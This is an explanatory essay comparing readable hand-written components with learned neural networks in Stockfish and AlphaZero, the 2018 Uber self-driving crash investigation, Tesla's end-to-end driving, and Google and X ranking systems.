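Suppose White can either take a pawn or retreat a bishop. After the retreat and Black's best reply, the evaluation is +0.2. Taking the pawn gives an evaluation of +1.2, but Black can then win a knight, lowering it to −1.8. The program assumes that Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so it retreats the bishop. It rejects the pawn capture because of a position that never appears on the board, so a list of the evaluation terms for the current position would not explain the move.

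A person can easily read a tree with two moves in it, but with about 25 possible moves at each turn, there are some 244 million ways to play the next six moves, counting White's and Black's moves separately. The program skips many of them. Once it has scored the retreat at +0.2, it can drop the pawn capture as soon as it finds the reply that wins the knight. With this shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, the program establishes for most rejected moves only that they are no better than the chosen one, not how bad they are.

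Even so, Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on average, according to the same slides. At that rate, it could examine 36 billion in three minutes, and a person would need more than 1,100 years to check them at one per second.

A chess program can print its predicted line of play, and a player who prefers another move can enter it and see how the program would reply. These partial traces are often all a strong player needs. But a full explanation of why the chosen move is best would also have to cover the rejected lines, whether the evaluation is hand-written or a neural network. The search is also why Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, even though they wrote its evaluation.

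Search also makes the effects of edits harder to predict. Halving the weight for king shelter has an obvious effect on one position's score, but it changes the scores of a vast number of positions in the search tree. The program will choose a different move only if those changes alter which line scores best, and nobody can work that out without running the search again.

### Stockfish replaces its formula

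Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced the change in August 2020. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", a design first used in programs for shogi (Japanese chess). The developers trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions, produced by moderately deep searches, so in effect it learned to estimate what such a search would find. A typical move changes only a small part of the input, so the program recalculates only the parts of the network that depend on it. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

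Chess players measure differences in strength in Elo points. A player who is *d* points stronger than an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. In a test of 60,000 games against the formula, the network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is 63% of the points, or a lead of about 93 Elo. A second test, with 40,000 longer games, gave 89. The network was slower to compute. The chess writer Sam Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reported that the new version examined about half as many positions a second. It won anyway because its scores were so much better. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, put the first official release with the network about 130 points ahead of the previous version, although the developers had also retuned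 the rest of the program.

The formula stayed in the program for three more years, but nobody developed it further. The developers deleted it in July 2023 and explained why in a note that survives as Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. They had hoped that the formula might supply extra inputs to the network or the search, but it never did. Stockfish now used it only when one side was so far ahead in material that speed mattered more than accuracy. It made up about 25% of the code and added only about 2 Elo points. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it weakened the program by between 1.7 and 2.4 points, with a margin of error of about one point. The developers called the formula probably the best evaluation of its class, but they saw this readable part of the program as the maintenance burden and knowingly accepted slightly weaker play to remove it.

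According to the Stockfish wiki, as quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*, the hand-written formula was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network. A player with that lead should score about 81%. The formula was more readable than the network, but it performed much worse at the same task.

Hand-designed features have since returned as inputs to the learned network. Stockfish 18 added "Threat Inputs", according to its release notes. The developers chose what these inputs record, but training determines how the network uses them. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, removed redundant threat features and added others for pairs of pawns, and it was up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18.

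### What the maintainers lost

If the old Stockfish overrated an attack, a maintainer could print the terms for that position, see that king safety was responsible and go to the code that computed it. The network produces a single number with no such breakdown. A maintainer who thinks the number is wrong can retrain the network, change its inputs or compensate elsewhere. *Stockfish 18* (counterdepth, 2026) describes one way to compensate, called "correction history", in which the search adjusts faulty evaluations by the network. Like the ripple-down rules that Compton wraps around other programs, it can improve the output without anyone finding the cause of the error.

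Some chess players also missed the old terms. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, syzygy and amchess (2023) disagreed about their value. According to amchess, terms such as passed pawns and space corresponded to the principles of Wilhelm Steinitz, the nineteenth-century world champion, and grandmasters compared them with the network's scores to find patterns. A poster in another forum thread, *Bad idea of the community*, also argued that the comparison helped people make sense of the network's choices. When amchess asked why the developers had not kept the formula as an option, syzygy replied that it was a lot of code. He also doubted that anyone had ever found its play human-like.

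The change made less difference to how developers decided what to put in the program. Even in the days of the formula, they tested and tuned its terms with Fishtest, a system that plays test games on computers lent by volunteers. A patch from 6 August 2020, quoted in the forum thread *Stockfish NNUE (Sergio 1817) vs Stockfish 060820 (Sergio 1817)*, shows how this works. Its author proposed using the new network only when material was fairly balanced, because the formula was faster and the difference mattered most in unbalanced positions. This was a sensible argument, but the patch still had to pass a test between two hypotheses, that it would gain 1.5 Elo points or that it would lose 0.5. As the games finish, the test calculates

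LLR = ln [ P(results if the gain is 1.5) / P(results if the loss is 0.5) ]

and stops when this reaches 2.94, which is a pass, or −2.94, which is a failure. Since *e*^2.94 is about 19, a patch passes when its results are about 19 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. This one passed its first test after 3,168 games, with 560 wins, 400 losses and 2,208 draws, and then went on to a test with longer games.

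A patch faces the same test whether it changes a formula, a network or the search, and it can pass without anyone knowing why it works. In the forum thread *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (Jouni and Pohl, 2025), Jouni joked that nobody knew where a sudden gain of about ten points came from, because Stockfish's development was "pure trial and error". Pohl named two causes, the new threat inputs and a patch that made the program run faster under certain test conditions. Jouni and Pohl could both be partly right, because testing patches separately shows which ones helped, even if nobody could have predicted the size of the gain.

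Stockfish's developers can work this way because each game takes little computing time and has a clear result. DEC could not have assembled 60,000 computers to test whether a new rule in XCON was an improvement, so XCON's maintainers had a much greater need to understand their rules.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its network had no human games to copy and no list of chess concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in it anyway, using Stockfish 8's hand-written terms and 116 concepts of their own. Their method, called probing, had four steps:

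1. Take positions from human games and compute the value *c* of a concept, such as mobility, with ordinary code.
2. Run the same positions through the network and record the 16,384 numbers, *z*, that each layer produces.
3. Fit a linear formula, *c* ≈ *w*·*z* + *b*, with a penalty on large weights so that it relies on only a small part of the layer.
4. Test the formula on 30,000 new positions. A score (*r*²) of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

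Probes predicted Stockfish 8's total score with an *r*² above 0.75 at the tenth layer once the network had trained for long enough. They were also good at detecting whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. Several pawn concepts were hard or impossible to find, possibly because the method favours concepts that depend on only a few numbers.

In all 12 of the extreme errors where the probe rated White much higher than Stockfish's formula did, White could take Black's queen. The formula doesn't need to account for a half-finished exchange, because Stockfish's search plays the exchange out. The probe had apparently picked up some lookahead inside AlphaZero's network.

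McGrath and colleagues then tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation from human concepts. When they used only piece counts, the weights settled close to the values that beginners learn. When they used broader concepts, material became important first during training, followed by king safety and mobility. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, had noticed much the same order before seeing the other results, by studying samples of 100 games between versions from different stages of training. He thought that AlphaZero first got better at judging material, and then at king safety.

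A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the concept. The study covered only the network, so it doesn't explain AlphaZero's search. Similar probes of language models have the first two problems as well.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

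*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for concepts that people did not already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues compared the lines of play that AlphaZero's search chose with inferior lines it rejected. For each concept, they looked for a set of weights *v*, with as few non-zero values as possible, that scored the chosen line at least as high as the rejected lines at every step (or at least as low, if the plan was to avoid something).

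Schut and colleagues kept a candidate concept only if examples of it could teach an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts did not distinguish AlphaZero's games well enough from human games.

Four grandmasters, including Kramnik, tried to learn some of the concepts that were left. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

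| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but they solved only 11 more puzzles. The second set may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players who practised without AlphaZero's help.

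The players' comments are better evidence that they understood something. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, where a pawn could immediately chase it away, while the grandmaster had moved it directly to e3. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster explained that moving to g5 provokes the pawn to advance, which weakens one of Black's plans and gives White a target. The grandmaster had to supply this justification in ordinary chess terms because AlphaZero provided only moves. Not every concept was so easy to learn. In another case, a player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed the move in a later puzzle on the same concept.

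### How much the readable formula helped

The hand-written formula's biggest advantage over the network was in tracing a score, because the formula divided the score into named terms and the network does not. Its advantage in tracing a move was small, since most of the explanation for a move lies in the search. Developers could easily predict how a new weight would change one position's score, but they still needed thousands of games to find out whether the change made the program stronger.

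The formula did moderately well on justification. Many of its terms had reasons that a chess player could give, but tuning helped to set their weights, and the network's 250-point Elo lead suggests that those reasons left out much of what makes a position good. The formula had a clearer advantage on label grounding, though not equally for every term. A pawn count is exact, but a score for "threats" also depends on someone's judgement of how much each threat matters. Probing has recovered some of these labels from AlphaZero, but it relied on Stockfish's old hand-written terms.

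## The 2018 Uber crash: tracing a fault in a modular driving system

Developers of driving systems, like those of Stockfish, test heavily, but they can't test every situation that might arise on the road, so investigators sometimes have to explain a failure after someone has died.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the main account.

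### From sensors to brakes

Uber's system was modular, meaning that it consisted of separate stages that passed named results to one another. Matt Ranney worked on Uber's simulators, and Ranney's slides from 6 March 2018, twelve days before the crash, show the sequence. Ranney, in *Inside a Self-driving Uber*, a recorded version of the talk, also explains which stages were learned:

1. Perception combined data from cameras, radars and a lidar (a laser scanner) into a list of objects, each with a label and a track of its past positions. This stage was "mostly learned models", trained on scenes in which people had drawn boxes around the objects.
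2. Prediction estimated where each object would be over the next few seconds. It mixed hand-coded algorithms with learned models.
3. Planning chose the car's path and enforced traffic laws. Ranney doesn't say how Uber built this stage, but the fixed limits that the NTSB describes look hand-written.
4. Controls turned the plan into steering, braking and acceleration.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the first two stages worked together. The system labelled each object "vehicle", "pedestrian", "bicycle" or "other". For most objects, the prediction stage used the label to assign a goal, so it generally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It then combined the goal with the object's track. But whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using its old track and treated the object as new. With only one position, it couldn't determine which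 way the object was moving.

The system assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and assumed they would stay where they were. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still use their observed speed and direction to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

### The last six seconds

The car's log recorded each change of label and predicted path:

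| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
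| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it to the right |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around it is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | | The operator takes the wheel |

The woman was walking from the car's left to its right. The system never labelled her a pedestrian. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the next lane. Even its plan to steer around her would have taken the car to the right, the direction she was walking.

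When the system finally recognised an emergency, it waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert her. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, as in this crash, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

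### What the log made easy to trace

Investigators had outlined these events within ten weeks. The radio station KJZZ (2018) reported on 24 May that, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the car had detected the woman six seconds before impact and registered a need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds. In the early account summarized by Just Auto, the system labeled her an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. The final report corrected the times slightly and added that the labels had switched repeatedly, which explains why the system kept losing her track.

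The named outputs made this reconstruction possible. Investigators could see that the label was wrong, that the prediction stage had used it, and which rule had then discarded the track. This was a failure of label grounding, since "vehicle" and "bicycle" did not describe a person on foot.

Investigators still needed Uber's cooperation. The company supplied the data and a playback of the sensor recordings, and its chief of staff was a member of the NTSB's vehicle automation group. The trace was also less informative about the learned perception stage, because the log shows which labels that stage assigned but not why. The NTSB says at one point that the system never labelled the woman a pedestrian because she was away from a crossing, and elsewhere that classifying objects is hard for any driving system. Neither statement explains why the label switched between "vehicle" and "other".

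### How reasonable parts combined badly

Most of the design choices had a plausible reason. Vehicles usually follow their lanes, and a system that can't identify an object can't predict its likely path. The NTSB gives no reason for discarding tracks, but a track might mislead if the earlier label had been wrong. Uber also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because Volvo's radars used the same frequencies as Uber's and the car's brake module couldn't rank competing commands from the two systems.

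Each time the system changed its label for the woman, it lost evidence that she was crossing, so it detected the danger late. By then its braking rules prevented hard braking, and Volvo's system was off. As with XCON's rules, someone could have read and approved each part without noticing what the parts would do together.

The braking rules show how hard it is to predict the effect of a single change. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s², but could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum. Stopping from 45 mph would have taken about 42 metres, which the car covered in 2.1 seconds, so a full stop was already impossible 1.2 seconds before impact.

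If Uber had removed only the one-second delay, the system would have sounded its alert and begun its gradual slowdown a second earlier, but it still would not have braked hard. If Uber had also allowed hard braking in unavoidable collisions, a rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. After the crash, Uber let braking increase four times as fast. With that change as well, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph. An engineer who looked at the delay alone could easily have overestimated the benefit of removing it.

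Uber's engineers knew that their prediction methods had weaknesses. *Uncertainty-aware Short-term Motion Prediction of Traffic Actors for Autonomous Driving* (Djuric, Radosavljevic and colleagues, 2018), written at Uber a few months after the crash, reports that most self-driving systems in use relied on engineered prediction. The common method projected an object's current motion forward, which worked less well over longer periods because it ignored the road and other traffic. Mercedes-Benz instead matched each vehicle to one or more lanes on the map and worked out its possible paths, which did well in most cases but couldn't model unusual ones. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) adds that this method is sensitive to errors in matching vehicles to lanes. Something similar happened in Tempe, where the system treated a person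 crossing a lane as a vehicle travelling along it.

Testing one stage at a time can also hide such problems. In one of the simulators Ranney describes, a game engine supplied the later stages with the output that would normally come from the perception stage. This let engineers vary a pedestrian's speed and see how the car responded. But if the game engine always supplied the correct label, the test would never show what happened when the label kept changing, and someone would have had to think of adding that fault.

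Uber could have foreseen at least part of the failure. In the mailing-list discussion *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a commenter signing as PBL argues that any process for identifying hazards should have revealed that the system made no provision for pedestrians away from crossings. Uber's training supports this, because it used motorised dummies on a closed course to teach operators to watch for such pedestrians. Operators also told investigators that they had encountered such pedestrians on the road. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash.

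Once investigators and engineers knew what had gone wrong, Uber could correct specific parts of the system. It made the system keep an object's tracking history when the object's label changed, and let it predict that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. It also removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a collision, and kept Volvo's safety systems on. When Uber replayed the sensor data through software from September 2018, the new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. Uber ran this test itself, and because the new software included other changes, the result doesn't show how much each correction helped.

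### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, rather than the software. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her last glance there began six seconds before impact and lasted about five. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

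It also found that Uber had contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and failure to address automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. In autumn 2017 it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors could check video of the operators but seldom did, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

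The NTSB expects experimental systems to make mistakes, so it emphasized the missing safeguards more than any one rule. Tests after the crash suggest that Volvo's standard braking system might have prevented the collision or reduced its severity. A readable design can help a safety team find dangerous combinations, but Uber had not assigned anyone to look for them full-time.

### One network instead of several stages

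Tesla now uses a single neural network for most of the driving task, an approach known as end-to-end driving. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI team, described it in a talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). The network receives camera video, the route and the car's own motion, and produces the next steering and acceleration commands. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of input comes to about two billion tokens, or units of data, which the network must reduce to about two. No separate stage has to label a pedestrian before the car can respond to her.

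Elluswamy says Tesla's earlier modular system was much easier to debug. Tesla gave it up partly because engineers found it hard to write down what people want from a driver. For example, entering the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle may be sensible if the road ahead is clearly empty, but it's hard to write a formula that weighs the puddle against the risk. He also argues that important information gets lost between perception and planning. The Tempe crash supports this, because Uber's prediction stage discarded the positions that would have shown the woman crossing.

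Joint training might reduce this kind of loss. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which Elluswamy explains that end-to-end training adjusts the whole network at once, from the controls back to the sensor inputs. Uber, by contrast, trained its object detectors on labelled examples.

Tesla's engineers can prompt the network for other outputs, such as nearby objects, traffic lights, a 3D reconstruction of the scene or an explanation in plain language. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, compares these outputs to reasoning traces. If a car parks too close to another, engineers can check whether the network misjudged the distance. NVIDIA promotes a similar feature in *What are the top AV development tools for manufacturers* (2026), saying that its Alpamayo models produce visible reasoning alongside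 the planned path. Some evidence suggests that interpretability doesn't have to reduce performance. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports fewer infractions and a higher route completion rate than the leading systems on CARLA, a simulated driving benchmark.

But these outputs are weaker evidence than Uber's labels. Uber's prediction stage used the label, so a wrong label helped cause what the car did. Tesla's outputs are auxiliary, and Elluswamy says only the control actions matter in the car. The network might label a pedestrian correctly and still fail to brake for her, much as a probe can find a concept in AlphaZero that the program doesn't use. The output is more closely tied to the action when the network writes out its reasoning before choosing what to do, but Elluswamy says this is too slow to do all the time.

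Elluswamy also argues that fixing one problem in a modular system often causes another, and that training a single network on all the examples together helps to avoid this. But the engineers still have to test each new version to find out what has changed. They replay old failures in a simulator, a neural network that generates video for all eight cameras. In one replay, a newer version gave more room to a pedestrian walking a dog at night. The test showed that the newer version handled the simulated scene better, but not which part of the network caused the change.

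### What regulators have established

Regulators have published much less about the causes of recent Tesla crashes than the NTSB did about Tempe. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems. One concerns a car that hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reports that NHTSA also began evaluating about 2.88 million Teslas in October 2025 because some had run red lights or entered opposing lanes while using Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's most advanced system.

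Hill and Parkinson (2026) report in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that an ongoing investigation has identified three more fatal US crashes in which FSD or Autopilot, another Tesla driver-assistance system, was reportedly engaged. Redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about such crashes. A record that a system was engaged doesn't establish that it caused the crash or what it detected. Some of the missing information reflects secrecy rather than a limit on what anyone could understand. Some of the older investigations also predate Tesla's switch to a single network, so end-to-end driving alone can't explain the difference between these records and the Tempe report.

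NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) announces an audit of the process and technical data behind Tesla's claim that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, meets federal vehicle standards. The audit could establish whether Tesla certified the car properly, but that is a different task from explaining one of the car's driving decisions.

### The case for keeping the stages

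Djuric and colleagues at Uber proposed a neural network for prediction but chose a simpler type, partly because they needed to debug and understand its decisions on public roads. Uber's safety engineers still considered explainability a problem despite the modular design. A year after the crash, Kenner (2019), in *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop*, listed it among the challenges for automated driving.

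An outside commentator, qwagrox, replies more directly to Elluswamy, arguing that engineers can inspect each module's output to find a fault and can test the modules separately. An end-to-end network may also learn the wrong cause. If drivers in the training data usually brake when the car ahead shows its brake lights, the network may learn to brake in response to those lights, even when the drivers were really braking for a red traffic light further on. But qwagrox accepts that small errors in one module can grow as they pass through the next.

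As a compromise, qwagrox proposes keeping the overall system divided into readable stages and using learned models inside them. Uber's 2018 system already had roughly that structure. The readable stages let investigators find where the system had lost the woman's track, but Uber had tested the car on that road over thousands of trips without correcting the rule that discarded the track.

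## Search and feed ranking: hand-made signals against learned ones

Like Uber's driving system, search engines and social feeds pass named results from one stage to the next. Engineers edit these systems constantly, and a single edit can change what millions of people see.

A ranking pipeline first fetches candidates, such as web pages that contain the search terms. It then computes each candidate's signals, which are features or combinations of features that help order the results. Finally, it combines each candidate's signals into a score and sorts the candidates by score.

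Suppose a search engine adds up three signals, for relevance, past clicks and quality, each between 0 and 1. On a search about chest pain, a content farm (a site full of cheap articles written to attract advertising) ranks above a hospital. An engineer fixes this by doubling the weight on quality:

| Search | Page | Relevance | Clicks | Quality | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
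| Chest pain | Content farm | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Chest pain | Hospital | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Tap washer | Plumber | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Tap washer | Newspaper | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

The hospital now comes first, but a newspaper's general article has also unintentionally overtaken the plumber's page about tap washers. The plumber leads by 0.6 on relevance and clicks combined and trails by 0.5 on quality, so the order reverses once the quality weight passes 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. The hospital overtakes the content farm at 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, so a weight of 1.18 would fix the hospital's ranking without changing the plumber's. But across millions of searches, many other pairs of pages swap places at some weight between 1 and 2, and raising the weight from 1 to 2 reverses them all. The engineer can find these reversals in stored searches by recalculating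 the scores, but not in searches that nobody has made yet.

### Google's reasons for hand-made signals

In 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In 2025 the court considered remedies, including making Google share data with competitors. The case made public two engineers' accounts of Google's ranking system. *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), a US Department of Justice exhibit, contains notes on a call between Hyung-Jin Kim, Google's lawyers and an expert witness. Kim, who had started Google's page quality team 17 years earlier, told them that engineers had hand-crafted almost every signal except RankBrain and DeepRank, which use language models.

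Kim's reason was that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix", which Kim considered a big advantage over Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Microsoft used machine learning to optimise very complex functions, and Kim thought this made it hard to know where to look when something went wrong. This is an opinion about a rival, and the notes contain no comparison of how quickly the two companies fixed faults. Google also had a legal reason to emphasise its engineers' work, because it was arguing that competitors could use its data to copy that work cheaply.

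"Hand-crafted" also turns out to include a lot of fitting to data. Engineers typically passed a measurement *x* through an S-shaped curve such as

*s*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*x* − *m*)))

where *m* is the midpoint and *k* sets the steepness. In the extreme case, someone looked at the data and picked the midpoint by hand. For most signals, Google fitted the curve by regression, using page content, clicks and the judgements of human raters. To take an invented example, let *x* be the number of links from trusted sites, with *m* = 20 and *k* = 0.2. A page with 30 links then gets 0.88. Moving the midpoint to 30 lowers that page to 0.5 but leaves a page with 100 links very close to 1. Kim's engineers could adjust edge cases in this way when, for example, a bad result attracted public attention.

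The second exhibit, *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), shows more clearly how Google's staff traced a result. Google used more than 100 raw signals. It combined their logarithms in weighted sums into fewer top-level signals, and designed each signal so that raising it always moved a page in the same direction. Nayak typed "james allan umass" into a search window and opened a debugging screen, which showed how Google had expanded the query, for instance by reading "umass" as "University of Massachusetts". The screen also listed the ten results, each with its total score and its score on every top-level signal. Nayak could then compare any two results signal by signal.

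An engineer with this screen can find out why one page ranked above another much more easily than a Stockfish maintainer can explain a score from the neural network. But the screen doesn't show whether a signal measures the right thing, and two signals that were easy to read had poor label grounding. Nayak described an early one that compared how often users clicked a link with how often Google showed it. People click more on links near the top, so the signal partly measured position, and using it would have reinforced whatever order Google already had. An engineer had to design a version that allowed for position. The other signal was links between pages, which Google treated as evidence of quality until advertisers built large sites of useless content to exploit this. Kim recalled that such sites paid students 50 cents an article.

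Nayak's examples also show why one setting may not suit every search. After reports that a Holocaust denier's page was the top result for "did the Holocaust occur", Google changed its ranking to put reliable results first. Varied results are useful for "Michael Jordan", a name several well-known people share, but they would be harmful for the Holocaust query. An engineer who knows exactly what a diversity signal does still has to work out where to apply it.

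### Where Google used learned models

Kim's "almost every signal" is a count, so it doesn't measure how much the few learned signals influenced the results. Nayak described one of the main ones, RankEmbed, which converts a query and a page into two lists of numbers and multiplies them to estimate how well they match. It was extremely fast and worked well on common queries but could do badly on rare ones. DeepRank, another learned signal, used BERT, an early language model. Google found that it could break DeepRank's output into parts that resembled the traditional signals, and that combining these parts with the traditional signals gave better results than before. According to Kim, who didn't know the details, a related system called eDeepRank was meant to make language-model signals more transparent in the same way.

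Navboost, another important signal, falls somewhere between hand-made and learned. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks*, Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, describes it as "just a big table" of how many clicks each page received for each query. Anyone with access can read an entry, and Google doesn't train a model to produce it. But the table covers the latest 13 months of clicks, so its effect on the ranking changes even without an engineer editing anything.

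By January 2025, according to Nayak, Google was rethinking its whole search system, with language models taking a larger role. Computing time was one constraint. Kim's account describes how Google built its ranking up to early 2025, and the share of hand-made signals may have fallen since.

Google's signals are fairly readable to its own engineers but almost entirely secret from everyone else. Leaked documents named parts of the ranking system but didn't give the curves or thresholds. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) reports that the company was still resisting court-ordered data disclosures in January 2026. Kim thought that the right thresholds were hard to find but that competitors could easily recover them from Google's logs. Nayak added that even a few hundred queries and their results would let a competitor approximate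 some signals and train a model to imitate them. The competitor would then have a working copy of those signals without knowing why Google had chosen them.

### What Twitter published in 2023

Twitter, now called X, released much of the code for its "For You" feed on 31 March 2023. Twitter said at the time that the system fetched about 1,500 tweets for each request from a pool of hundreds of millions. A neural network with about 48 million parameters took in thousands of features and estimated ten probabilities for each tweet, such as the chance that the user would like it or reply to it. The system multiplied each probability by a weight and added the results. It then applied filters and hand-written heuristics.

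The 2023 system had hand-made inputs, a learned model in the middle and hand-written rules at the end. The inputs were not always easy to interpret. *Awesome Twitter Algo*, Brigadir and Boykis's annotated guide to the code, quotes Twitter's documentation for a simpler model that did some of the early sorting. That model had been trained several years earlier and "uses some very strange features". *Twitter Algorithm Review*, by Pashanomics, notes that this model and the main one seemed to give likes different weights. Raising the value of likes in the final formula would therefore not help a tweet that the earlier model had already discarded.

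The release let readers reconstruct the order of the stages and many of the rules. For example, if a tweet's author paid for Twitter Blue, the system multiplied the tweet's score by 4 for users who followed the author and by 2 for users who didn't. But Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, warns against concluding that subscribers reached two to four times as many people. The effect on reach depends on the user, the tweet and how people respond to what they see, so only an experiment could measure it.

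Readers also couldn't work out why a particular user saw a particular tweet, because Twitter withheld the trained models and user data to protect privacy. It withheld much of its abuse-detection code to stop people from gaming it. Publishing everything would have ended this secrecy, but the feedback between users and the ranking would still have made the system complex.

Even the formula's weights were missing from the main code, because Twitter changed them often and stored them elsewhere. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* reports that each weight in the code was zero by default. Someone who read only the code therefore couldn't have told how much each action counted. The figures Twitter published separately also changed, which probably explains why that guide gives a reply a weight of 13.5 while Brigadir and Boykis give 27.

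People also drew wrong conclusions from readable names in Twitter's code. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, corrected early reports that Twitter was suppressing tweets about Ukraine. Those reports relied on a label that belonged to Spaces, Twitter's live audio service. Some people also mistook numbers from a search tool for the feed's ranking weights. The code used a label called "author_is_elon" to collect statistics during experiments, though the name suggested a boost for Elon Musk, the company's owner. Musk may still have benefited indirectly if engineers dropped changes that made his numbers worse.

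### X's redesign and what it left in place

In January 2026 X published a new system and wrote that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Instead of thousands of features, a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) receives the user's history of likes, replies and other actions and predicts what they will do with each candidate post. X said this made its data pipelines much simpler. Stockfish's developers had a similar reason for deleting their hand-written formula.

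Paul reports in *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license* that the release had about 100 files and just under 10,000 lines of code. Readers could see which filters ran and in what order, so they could tell that a muted word would remove a post. The score was still a weighted sum of predicted actions, but X published the weights only as symbols, without their values. Someone who knew the ten probabilities could have calculated a score in 2023 but not in January 2026, although the new design looked much simpler.

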